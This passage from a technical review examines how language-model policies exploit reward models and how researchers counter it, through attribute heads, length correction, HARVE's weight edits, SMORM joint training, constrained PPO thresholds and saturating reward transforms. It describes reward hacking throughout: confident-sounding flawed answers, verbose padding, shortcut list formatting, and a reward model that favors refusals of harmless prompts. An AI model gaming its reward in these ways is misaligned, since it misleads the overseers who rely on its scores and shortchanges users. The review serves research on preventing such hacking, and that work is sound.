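| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the changes to the stronger models that wrote the HelpSteer2 responses. Nearly all of those responses were coherent (the average rating was 3.64 out of 4), so factual accuracy mattered more in deciding which were helpful.

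A rough calculation suggests that shared rating errors contribute too. If annotators' errors on two attributes were independent, the correlation between the ratings could not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Taking the annotators' agreement of 0.79 as the reliability of one rating, the average of three ratings has a reliability of

(3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

The reliabilities for helpfulness and correctness are almost equal, so the ceiling on their correlation is also about 0.92. The measured correlation is slightly higher, at 0.943, but agreement only approximates reliability. An annotator who misunderstood the prompt would also make errors on both attributes, without any halo effect.

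Even with independent ratings, several heads could learn the same cue. Because the heads share a backbone, any of them can give weight to confident wording if it helped predict that head's ratings. Averaging the heads' scores does not weaken a cue that raises them all equally.

### Removing length from the other scores

Length is the cue that developers have worked hardest to remove. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that rating verbosity separately helps a reward model distinguish length from quality, whereas a model trained on pairwise choices may treat length as a sign of quality. ArmoRM has a separate verbosity head, but most of its other scores still rose with verbosity, so a separate head may not be enough. This does not directly test their argument, because ArmoRM's frozen backbone was trained on pairwise choices and its heads on several datasets.

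The correction that Wang, Xiong and colleagues applied to each attribute score can be written as

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

They set each λ to bring the correlation with verbosity to zero on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated on several attributes. They use Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. With the more common Pearson correlation, λ would be the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the verbosity score, which is the average number of points the attribute gains for each additional point of verbosity.

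Suppose λ is 0.6 for helpfulness. A response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity has an adjusted helpfulness score of 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.8. If padding raises the two scores to 3.6 and 3, the adjusted score is still 1.8. But if some padding raises helpfulness by a full point for each point of verbosity, the adjusted score rises by 0.4 per point. The correction removes the average relationship between the two scores in the reference data, so training can still reward responses that depart from that average. The correction can also penalize a response whose extra length is useful, if the helpfulness head raises its score too little for that length.

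The correction also does nothing about cues that the verbosity score does not measure. For example, ArmoRM still favored responses that expressed confidence when Leng and colleagues tested it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, removed length while training the reward model. Their model has two linear heads on the same features, one for quality and one for length. It learns from ordinary pairwise choices by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the sum of the two scores. The team added a second loss:

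length loss = |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

Length is measured in tokens, and the model computes both correlations within each training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. If annotators tended to choose longer responses, the length head can account for that preference instead of the quality head. The team then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone. The second loss also changes the features that both heads use, whereas ArmoRM's correction leaves those features unchanged.

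To test the method, Chen and colleagues had a judge model compare each policy's responses with those of the starting model. Judge models can also favor long answers, so the team ran many training configurations and compared policies at similar average lengths. Their method nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At a given length, it also produced better policies than an ordinary reward model, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no value network. Subtracting a length penalty from an ordinary reward helped less. A stronger KL penalty limited how much responses lengthened but also reduced the policy's win rate.

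This is good evidence that an additional head can reduce a known exploit. It is weaker evidence about named attributes, because the quality head learned from overall preferences and the policy never trained on the length score. The method also needs a measure of whatever it removes. Counting tokens is easy, but measuring confidence would require ratings or another model. Removing all correlation with confidence could do harm, since some responses sound confident because they are right.

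### How recent scalar models fail

Newer reward models still make errors related to tone. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of responses, one good and one with a flaw that its presentation may hide. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, a language model rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers are almost the same length as the good ones, so a preference for length alone cannot explain the models' errors. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

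The team tested eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy depended heavily on the type of flaw. This table shows five of the 13 types, with a simple average over the eight models:

| Flaw | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
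| Qualifications removed | 21% | 60% | 77% |
| Part of a legal test missing | 46% | 62% | 79% |
| Fluent factual errors | 62% | 72% | 81% |
| Invented sources | 34% | 77% | 98% |
| Burden of proof reversed | 87% | 97% | 100% |

The first row is the most direct test of confident tone. The flawed answers drop words such as "likely" and "generally" and present their conclusions as certain. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the overconfident version in nearly four out of five pairs, even though it always detected a reversed burden of proof, which is a serious legal error.

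Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the models without retraining them. For each model, they chose the three or four professional flaws that it handled worst on a small training set. They took the pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed response and averaged the difference between the two responses' features. Each flaw thus gave a direction in feature space, often from fewer than ten pairs. Their method, HARVE, reduces the head's sensitivity to these directions:

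new weights = w − α × P × w

Here w is the head's list of weights, and P projects it onto the space that the directions span. Setting α to 1 removes that part of the weights completely, and a larger value reverses it. The team chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 using separate validation pairs.

On new examples of the chosen flaws, accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points on average, a larger gain than fine-tuning produced. The model that had preferred overconfident answers improved from 46% to 83% across its chosen flaws. On the remaining types of flaw, five models improved and three got slightly worse. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the edit raised the same 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chat from 32% to 64% but lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 36% to 29%.

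The edit also showed that the models' errors did not come from a general preference for polished style. The team estimated a style direction by comparing the features of long and short good responses. Removing only that direction lowered accuracy on the chosen flaws by about 1 point on average, while removing the full directions raised it by about 17 points. A single style correction, like ArmoRM's verbosity correction, would therefore probably leave many of these errors.

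The same edit could work on a multi-attribute model with linear heads, because editing each head and adding the results is equivalent to editing a fixed-weight sum. Developers would still need examples of each flaw in advance, and a policy might find other flaws. Liu and colleagues did not train policies against the edited models. RewardHackBench's results do not include multi-attribute models, so they do not show whether removing a qualification would raise only a correctness score or also the helpfulness and coherence scores.

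## Direct comparisons with scalar reward models

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran the most direct test of attribute scores against scalar ones. They expected attribute scores to make hacking harder but attribute models to be weak on their own, because careful ratings are much scarcer than pairwise choices, so they trained one network to produce both kinds of score. This joint model resisted hacking better than the scalar models they compared it with, even when the policy trained only on the overall score. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for training reward models on attribute labels than for using attribute scores as rewards.

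### One network with two kinds of score

The joint model, SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model), has a backbone that feeds one linear head for an overall score and five more for the HelpSteer2 attributes. Training minimizes the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on pairwise choices and the squared-error loss on ratings, and both losses update the backbone. The choices and ratings can come from different datasets. The two losses have equal weight by default, and the balance matters only at the extremes. When the rating loss had ten times the weight, the scalar head did slightly worse on RewardBench than a scalar model trained alone. When it had a hundredth of the weight, the attribute heads did slightly worse than an attribute model trained alone.

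Zhang and colleagues compute a reward from this network in three ways. SMORM-F uses only the scalar head, SMORM-L averages the attribute heads, and SMORM-M averages the scalar and attribute scores. All the heads are linear and share features, so each version is equivalent to a single linear head.

The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with PPO on 20,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of pairwise choices. Another 1,000 examples were used for evaluation. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback. In the "in-distribution" tests, the reward models were trained on 20,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the same dataset as the policy's prompts. In the "out-of-distribution" tests, they were trained on Skywork80K, a different preference dataset. The ratings came from HelpSteer2 in both settings. PPO ran for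 one pass through the data with no KL penalty, and best-of-n went up to n = 405, a KL of about 5.

The competitors included a plain scalar model, ODIN with its separate length head, and a scalar model and an attribute model trained separately and then averaged. The last was GRM, the Generalizable Reward Model, which Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. GRM keeps the language model's original output layer next to the reward head and goes on training it to generate text:

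loss = (1 − α) × pairwise loss + α × text-generation loss

The second term is there to stop reward training from distorting what the backbone learned in pretraining. GRM uses no attribute labels.

### Results under PPO and best-of-n

With 2-billion-parameter reward models and unfamiliar prompts, SMORM-F and SMORM-M earned the highest gold scores under both PPO and best-of-n sampling. The gold score of GRM, a specialized scalar method, rose during PPO but fell as best-of-n pressure increased. The score of ODIN, the other specialized scalar method, fell during PPO and rose modestly under best-of-n.

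During PPO, the separately trained pair's gold score rose steadily, and the pair beat both GRM and ODIN. Under best-of-n, however, adding the attribute model made selection worse than using the plain scalar model alone. This difference is surprising because Gao and colleagues had found that proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M. A policy trained on SMORM-F never receives an attribute score, so the attribute ratings could affect the policy only by changing the backbone's features. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the attribute heads alone, which leaves open how well attribute scores would work as the only reward.

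A difference in scale between the scalar and attribute scores may also explain why the two versions are similar. Bradley-Terry scores, unlike attribute ratings, have no fixed range. One Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. If SMORM's scalar scores also vary more widely than its attribute scores, the scalar scores would largely determine the average, and SMORM-M would behave like SMORM-F regardless of what the attribute heads had learned.

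On familiar prompts, gold scores rose and then fell during PPO with the plain scalar model and GRM, but kept rising with both versions of SMORM. Under best-of-n with the smaller reward models, the gold score fell with the plain scalar model, leveled off with GRM, and kept rising with SMORM.

With 7-billion-parameter reward models and unfamiliar prompts, neither the plain scalar model nor GRM showed clear hacking. SMORM still earned higher gold scores, and its lead over GRM was larger than on familiar prompts. The joint model therefore provided a better reward in this setting, but its advantage did not come from preventing a collapse, because the other models did not collapse. The supposedly harder test oddly produced less hacking, possibly because Skywork80K gave the reward models about four times as many comparisons as the familiar-prompt tests did, and more data and larger models both reduce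 overoptimization.

### How weak an attribute model can be

The separate pair probably did poorly in best-of-n because its attribute model was weak. The table gives RewardBench accuracy, where guessing scores 50. The scalar and joint models use 400,000 pairwise comparisons in the UltraFeedback rows and 40,000 in the HelpSteer2 rows.

| Reward model size and rating data | Scalar alone | Attributes alone | SMORM-F | SMORM-L |
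|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| 2B, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| 7B, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

The 2-billion-parameter attribute models were barely better than guessing. At 7 billion parameters, attribute models matched or nearly matched scalar ones. On RM-Bench, which pairs responses that differ subtly or in style, all four attribute models scored between 50.2 and 57.2.

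A simple calculation shows why adding a weak score hurts best-of-n. Suppose a scalar score equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting by that score captures 71% of the gain from perfect selection. Averaging it with pure noise of the same variance as the error lowers the figure to 58%. PPO takes the policy much further from its starting responses than best-of-n does, and the attribute model may have restrained it there, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

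*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a study of image generation, similarly hypothesizes that weak reward models are easier to hack because they agree less with human judgment, so policies can find shortcuts. If so, adding a weak score to a reward could add exploits as well as noise.

Some of the weakness came from how the attributes were combined. SMORM-L averages them with equal weights, so verbosity counts as much as correctness, whereas the HelpSteer2 team had tuned the weight of each attribute. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained a gating network to set the weights, as ArmoRM does, the score of the 7-billion-parameter model in the table's last row rose from 79.9 to 89.0. A 70-billion-parameter attribute model trained on HelpSteer2 scored slightly lower, at 88.8. However, this gain also depended on pairwise data, which was used to train the gating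 network.

Joint training made the attribute heads' style scores less erratic. RM-Bench includes pairs of responses written in the same style, which should get similar complexity scores. In an attribute model trained alone, the difference in predicted complexity had a variance of 1.29 across these pairs, larger than the variance for helpfulness. After joint training, the complexity variance fell to 0.11, and the better response's average advantage in helpfulness rose from 0.08 to 0.43.

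### What the gold score leaves open

In the usual gold-score experiment, the gold model also labels the proxy's training data, so any later disagreement between the two must come from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's preferences. In the unfamiliar-prompt tests, however, the proxies were trained on Skywork80K's labels and the gold model on Unified-Feedback's. If the two sets of labels favor different qualities, a policy could satisfy Skywork's annotators perfectly and still lose gold score. Some of the apparent hacking could therefore be a difference in preferences between the datasets, and HelpSteer2's ratings might help simply by bringing the proxy's preferences closer to the gold model's.

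The gold model may also be too small relative to the larger proxies. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. The larger SMORM proxies and the gold model both have 7 billion parameters and come from the Mistral family. They may therefore make the same errors, which would hide hacking and could help explain why the larger scalar model looked safe.

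Results from a second judge partly address these worries. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare how policies trained with different rewards responded to 500 prompts. With HelpSteer2's human ratings, the SMORM-F policy won 75.7% of comparisons against the plain scalar model's policy and 69.5% against GRM's. With UltraFeedback ratings, which GPT models had produced, it won 71.3% and 65.7%. Preferences shared by GPT-4o and the GPT models that produced the ratings can't explain the advantage, since it was at least as large with human ratings. However, Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, which may have favored longer responses.

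The GRM results are harder to reconcile. In SMORM's familiar-prompt tests, GRM's gold score rose and then fell during PPO. Yang and colleagues used the same policy model and gold model, but in their experiments GRM's gold score rose under both PPO and best-of-n. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-n, it reached about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the plain scalar model.

The benchmark results also conflict. Zhang and colleagues copied GRM's RewardBench scores from the original paper, where several versions beat the plain scalar model. When they trained GRM themselves with text-generation weights from 0.01 to 10, it always scored below the scalar model, even at the recommended setting of 0.01. They take this as evidence that GRM is unstable. But their version might also have been weaker than the original, in which case the comparison overstates SMORM's advantage. An independent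 rerun of all the methods would be the best way to find out.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic labels may not reflect real use and say they could not afford human labels. The same limitation applies to SMORM.

### What the theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues offer Theorem 1 to explain why the scalar head works so well alone. It states that, for every prompt and response,

average attribute score ≥ c × scalar score − ε

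where c and ε are constants. A high scalar score would then guarantee a reasonable average across the attributes, even though nobody looks at the attribute heads.

The proof treats every head as a linear prediction from the same features. It first replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared-error loss, which gives simple formulas for the best weights but can change the direction of the scalar head. It then splits the attribute heads' weights into a part in the same direction as the scalar head's weights and a remainder. The first part contributes c times the scalar score. The features are bounded, so the remainder can add or subtract at most a fixed amount, ε.

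How much this guarantees depends on the size of ε. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a response with a scalar score of 4 has an attribute average between 1 and 3, and one with a scalar score of 2 has an average between 0 and 2. The first could average 1.2 and the second 1.8, so the response with the higher scalar score would have the lower attribute average. The paper does not show that ε is small in practice.

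The theorem also concerns predicted attribute scores, not true quality, so the inequality still holds if confident wording raises both the scalar score and the predicted correctness score of a false answer. The proof doesn't require training the heads jointly, either. A developer could freeze an ordinary scalar model, fit attribute heads to its features afterward, and get an inequality of the same form. Theorem 1 therefore can't explain why joint training makes the scalar head more robust.

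The main assumption is that the relationship between the scalar score and the attribute ratings, summed over the attributes, is strictly positive. If the sum is zero, c is also zero and the bound is vacuous. HelpSteer2 allows a rough check. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked the HelpSteer2 annotators to choose between responses after rating them. The strength of the annotators' preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

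The other attributes' correlations with helpfulness limit how they can relate to preference. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at 0.06, so its correlation with preference could be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.48. Doing the same for every attribute gives these lowest possible values:

| Attribute | Lowest possible correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 (measured) |
| Correctness | 0.71 |
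| Coherence | 0.08 |
| Complexity | −0.26 |
| Verbosity | −0.38 |

Even these add up to about 1.05, so the assumption looks safe on this dataset. The check is approximate, because it mixes correlations between ratings with correlations between differences in ratings, and the same annotators supplied both the ratings and the choices. The assumption is also weak, since helpfulness and correctness can keep the sum high enough even when preference correlates negatively with other attributes. A guarantee about the average therefore doesn't protect any single attribute.

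Theorem 2 is closer to the mechanism that the experiments suggest. It concerns Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Ratings add information about the shared backbone, so with enough data the variance of the scalar head's predictions falls. A lemma connects this to pairwise accuracy:

average error in predicted preference probability ≤ ¼ × √(2 × mean squared error of the scores)

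A mean squared error of 0.08, for example, limits the average error to 10 percentage points. The argument assumes that the predictions are unbiased, so it doesn't cover annotators who consistently reward a confident tone. It would also apply to almost any additional labels that depend on the same features, whether or not those labels divide quality into attributes.

### Attributes or just more labels?

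SMORM was trained on both pairwise choices and ratings, while the plain scalar model was trained only on the choices. Showing that attributes caused the improvement would require a third model trained on the same choices plus one overall rating per response. Zhang and colleagues did not include this control in their policy experiments.

In one SMORM benchmark test, both models trained on the same responses. UltraFeedback's attribute ratings were converted into pairwise choices, and a 3-billion-parameter scalar model trained on those choices scored 52.9 on RewardBench. A SMORM model trained on the same choices and the original ratings scored 56.4 with its scalar head. Since the responses were the same, the gain came from the labels. But the ratings also record how much better one response is than another, which the conversion discards, so the gain may not come from rating attributes separately.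 Both scores are also close to chance.

In a cleaner comparison, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another on helpfulness alone. Adding the other four attributes did not improve the overall RewardBench score, which was 92.4 for the five-attribute model and 93.0 for the helpfulness model. The five-attribute model did slightly better in one of the benchmark's four categories, which tests whether models can tell great answers from good ones (85.5 against 84.2).

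The team then combined ratings and choices without using the other attributes. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the helpfulness model and accounted for preference strength scored 93.7, compared with 92.7 when the same method started from the base model. Choices evidently contain information that ratings miss, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. So at least some of the benefit of combining ratings with choices does not depend on splitting quality into attributes. The team later used a scalar model to train policies.

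Multiple heads can be useful even if they don't score different attributes. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three linear heads on one backbone reduced overoptimization during PPO about as well as three separate reward models did.

None of these results rules out a benefit from attributes under optimization. HelpSteer2-Preference compared the two types of rating model only on RewardBench, and the three-headed model was not compared with an attribute version. *STAGE* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of separate scoring, with two PPO baselines built on the same 15 criteria. In one, a judge model combines the criteria into a single score from 1 to 5. In the other, the judge scores each criterion separately, and the reward is the equally weighted average of those scores. Both use the same pool of 20,000 prompts and train for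 600 steps. Tracking an independent gold score in such a pair would test whether separate scoring makes the reward harder to hack, although a judge that reads written criteria may fail differently from learned heads.

### Several rewards in image generation

Image generators offer a test with more varied rewards. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with PPO. One reward, GenEval, checks whether an image contains the objects requested in the prompt, in the right arrangement. When GenEval was the only reward, the model soon learned to draw the right objects with simplified or missing backgrounds.

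Adding HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences, produced richer scenes and more natural compositions. It also reduced and delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. With enough training the shortcuts could still dominate, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early as well. These conditions were favorable to combining rewards because the two rewards come from separate evaluators that measure different things, which should make their errors less alike than those of attribute heads on a shared backbone.

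The evidence is a visual comparison of sample images, and the delay in hacking may be partly due to slower training. In a related experiment, the newer model reached a GenEval score of 0.924 when trained on three equally weighted rewards and 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone for the same number of steps. The older model scored 0.499 and 0.639, respectively. Liang and colleagues criticize KL penalties on the same grounds, because the penalties slowed reward growth but led to similar hacking once the reward reached the same level. Comparing single-reward and multi-reward models at equal GenEval scores would show whether the second reward does more than slow training.

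### Benchmark accuracy and resistance to hacking

Many papers on attribute models report only benchmark accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, trained a reward model with ten heads for safety rules, such as preventing discrimination. A 70-billion-parameter language model rated the training responses on each rule. The team noticed that rules with widely spread ratings were worse at identifying the response that humans preferred. On one dataset, the correlation between a rule's accuracy and its entropy, a measure of this spread, was −0.96. They therefore set each rule's weight from its entropy H:

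weight = e^(−H/2) / (sum of e^(−H/2) over all ten rules)

A rule with one unit less entropy than another gets about 1.65 times the weight. The model using these weights scored 88.5% on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the same pretrained reward model scored 82.7%, and one that started from an ordinary language model scored 66.6%.

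The lowest figure is mostly due to one task. On harmless prompts that a model should answer, that Bradley-Terry model preferred the right response only 13.6% of the time, apparently because it had learned to favor refusals. On the other four tasks, it scored between 84.5% and 99.3%. With a different backbone, the multi-head model with equal weights scored 77.7%, below the comparable Bradley-Terry model's 79.3%, though entropy weights still did best, at 83.1%. As with SMORM, the two kinds of model learned from different labels, so the advantage can't be attributed to the multiple heads alone.

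Li and colleagues did not train a policy against their model, and their weights reflect how reliable each rule was on the training data. A policy trained to maximize the model's score may produce responses on which the most heavily weighted rule is wrong.

Reward model errors that barely affect benchmark accuracy can matter much more under optimization. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a flaw that makes a reward model score it above any response without the flaw. On a benchmark of ordinary responses, the flaw might lower the model's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. In best-of-n sampling with n = 405, a third of prompts will have at least one flawed sample, and the reward model will select a flawed one every time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model can make the flaw common.

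Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that had nearly equal accuracy but led to different results when used for selection. For video generation, *SoliReward* (2025) compared a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with one that also learned from tied pairs. Their accuracy was comparable, but reinforcement learning using the model trained with ties produced better videos. The standard model gave larger advantages to the top-ranked videos in each group, so it pushed the policy harder toward whatever it rated highest.

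## How far each score can be pushed before it misleads

A score that separates good responses from bad ones early in training can become misleading as the policy pushes it higher. When a reward combines several scores, each may become misleading at a different time. Suppose raising the coherence score stops improving responses after 200 training steps, while raising the correctness score keeps improving them until step 600. Stopping at step 200 gives up later gains in correctness, but continuing to step 600 trains the policy for another 400 steps to raise a coherence score that no longer reflects quality.

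Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by holding each score at its own limit or by rewarding the policy less for raising a score that is already high.

### Finding the turning points

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran what they believe was the first study of overoptimization in a combined reward, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of human conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The reward combined two scores. METEOR measured how closely GPT-2's line matched the real next line, counting synonyms and phrasing as well as exact words. The intent score was 1 if a classifier put both lines in the same category, such as a question or a directive, and 0 otherwise.

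The gold score averaged six other text metrics, three measuring overlap with the real next line and three measuring the length and variety of the policy's wording. The team chose these metrics so that pushing METEOR or intent too far would lower the gold score, not because they matched human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether turning points differ between scores and whether it helps to avoid pushing scores past them, but not that turning points are common.

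The team trained policies on METEOR and intent separately, using PPO with no KL penalty and five random seeds. In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell. The team then pooled the measurements from these runs and fitted a surface that predicts the gold score for any combination of the two scores. The surface's highest point did not match the points where the gold score began to fall in the separate runs. The team attributes this to the scores being correlated, so that training on one also changes the other.

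A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let a and b be two scores, and suppose that

quality = 2a − a² + 2b − b²

which is highest when both scores are 1. If training raises a and leaves b at 0, quality peaks at a = 1. If each point of a also brings half a point of b, quality keeps rising until a = 1.2, because the gains from b outweigh the first losses from a. If each point of a costs half a point of b, quality peaks at a = 0.4. A developer who looked only at a would find a different limit in each case.

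The results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, because the experiment used only one pair of scores and did not vary their correlation. The joint turning point is also an estimate from the peak of a fitted surface, and no run reached that combination of scores.

### Holding each score at its limit

Moskovitz and colleagues then used the turning points as thresholds. In the version they call μ-PPO, the policy stays as close as it can to its starting point while its average scores reach the thresholds:

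maximize: −KL(policy, starting policy)

subject to: average METEOR ≥ 0.23 and average intent ≥ 0.48

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and combine everything into one expression:

L = −KL + μ₁ × (METEOR − 0.23) + μ₂ × (intent − 0.48)

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it, keeping the multipliers at or above zero. If average intent is 0.40, the last parenthesis equals −0.08, so training increases μ₂ to lower L. This gives intent more weight in the policy's updates. Once average intent passes 0.48, the parenthesis turns positive, μ₂ shrinks, and staying close to the starting policy matters more again.

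At each step, the policy still trains on a weighted sum, but unlike in an ordinary combined reward, the weights depend on how far each score has risen. To keep training stable, the team mapped each multiplier to a weight between 0 and 1 and gave the KL term a weight of 2 minus their sum.

In ξ-PPO, each score has to equal its threshold. The multipliers can become negative, so a policy that overshoots earns more by lowering the score. The team compared five methods:

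| Method | Goal | Treatment of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum, with a KL limit | Ignores them |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize squared distance from the thresholds | Fixed weights |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting policy | Each score at least at its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting policy | Each score equal to its threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximize a weighted sum | Each score at most at its threshold |

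μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best gold scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO, intent kept rising past its threshold, which may explain the small gap. All-PPO kept both scores below their limits but did less well, apparently because training was unstable: in one run, the multipliers and scores swung widely. Even in simple settings, the theory behind this kind of training guarantees only that the averages over training settle down, not that the final policy does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) pursues a guarantee for the final policy in a related problem, where the constraints set minimum scores.

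Lowering the thresholds by 10% made ξ-PPO improve faster at first but level off at a lower gold score. Raising them by 10% led to overoptimization. The joint turning point also worked better than the two separate ones. When the team trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO, whose fixed weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

The comparison was fair to PPO because the team used ten preliminary runs to tune its weights and ten to find the thresholds. But they used the same gold score to set the thresholds and to judge the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting that score. The policies were also weak. In one sample, ξ-PPO replied "What did you do?" to a speaker who said that New York University had rejected them.

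### The cost of finding the limits

To avoid the preliminary runs, the team tried using the Nelder-Mead method to find thresholds during training. For two scores, the method keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. The policy trains until it reaches each pair, and the team measures the gold score there. The method then replaces the worst pair with one on the opposite side of the triangle, moves further in that direction if the result is good, and shrinks the triangle if nothing helps.

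This search took 256,000 training steps, while ten preliminary runs and a final one took about 1.4 million. Its gold scores were strong, but in one run it settled on a local peak instead of the best combination. The team also cautions that few threshold pairs were achievable, so the search's first triangle of pairs may already have included a reasonable one.

All of these methods need gold scores during training. If people provide those scores, developers have to keep pausing training to collect new ratings. A reward with five attributes would also require a search over five thresholds instead of two.

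The constraints apply to average scores, so some responses can exceed a limit if others fall below it. Limits on individual scores also don't cover every failure. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes overoptimization of one proxy from failures that arise when several scores interact in a combined reward.

### Making high scores worth less

Developers can use saturation, which reshapes each score so that the policy gains little by pushing it very high. They then don't need gold scores during training to locate the turning point. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a reason to focus on high scores. In its analysis, a proxy that ranks the best responses in reverse order can look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, but the win rate collapses as the KL divergence from that point grows.

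Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a saturating reward from the Bradley-Terry model. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. The model gives the probability of this as

P(good) = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference response's score. They wanted a policy that makes each response more likely according to its chance of being good:

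target probability ∝ starting probability × P(good)^(1/γ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and a smaller γ allows more change. A standard result gives the policy that maximizes the average of a reward u, minus γ times the KL divergence from the starting policy:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(u/γ)

The two expressions match if e^u equals P(good), so the reward should be

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

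Under the log-sigmoid transform, raising a response's score from four points below the reference to three points below adds 0.97 to the reward. Going from the reference to one point above adds 0.38, and going from three points above to four adds only 0.03.

If one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores with γ = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about ten, compared with 1.01 for transformed scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell such responses apart, so the larger shift would mostly amplify noise.

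The reference score has to suit the prompt. If it is too low, the reward flattens before the response is good enough, and too high a reference leaves the transform with almost no effect. The team's default was the 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's responses. Subtracting a reference score also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores, which would otherwise affect where the reward flattens.

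### Why adding transformed scores works like "and"

With one score, the transform cannot change which response best-of-n selects, because it keeps the responses to each prompt in the same order. With several scores, it can change the order of the totals. Suppose that, for a given response, people's judgments of two attributes A and B are independent. Then

P(good on both) = P(good on A) × P(good on B)

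and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(good on both) = log σ(r_A − r_A,ref) + log σ(r_B − r_B,ref)

Adding the transformed scores therefore rewards a response for being good on A and on B. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example with two responses whose raw totals are equal. The table measures the raw scores from each attribute's reference:

| | Balanced response | Uneven response |
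|---|---|---|
| Raw score on A | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| Raw score on B | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Raw total | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| P(good on A) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| P(good on B) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| P(good on both) | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Transformed total | −0.21 | −0.81 |

Training on raw totals treats the responses equally, while training on transformed totals with γ = 1 favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. The uneven response could not catch up by improving further on B, because even a perfect score there would leave its transformed total at −0.80, whereas a raw sum would keep rising with B.

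The independence assumption may fail for attribute ratings. If a halo effect makes annotators judge A and B alike, a response with a 0.9 probability of being good on each could also have a 0.9 probability of being good on both, rather than the 0.81 that independence implies. The transform also requires score differences to correspond to preference probabilities. Differences between ratings from 0 to 4 do not, so developers would need to convert the scores of HelpSteer2-style heads first.

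### Results for transformed sums

The team tested the transform on helpfulness and harmlessness, using two 220-million-parameter reward models and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They trained with PPO at several strengths of KL penalty. When they used a single reward, the transformed version had higher win rates at every level of KL divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. It also made the policy less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, two shortcuts for raising the reward. Neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid function helped on its own.

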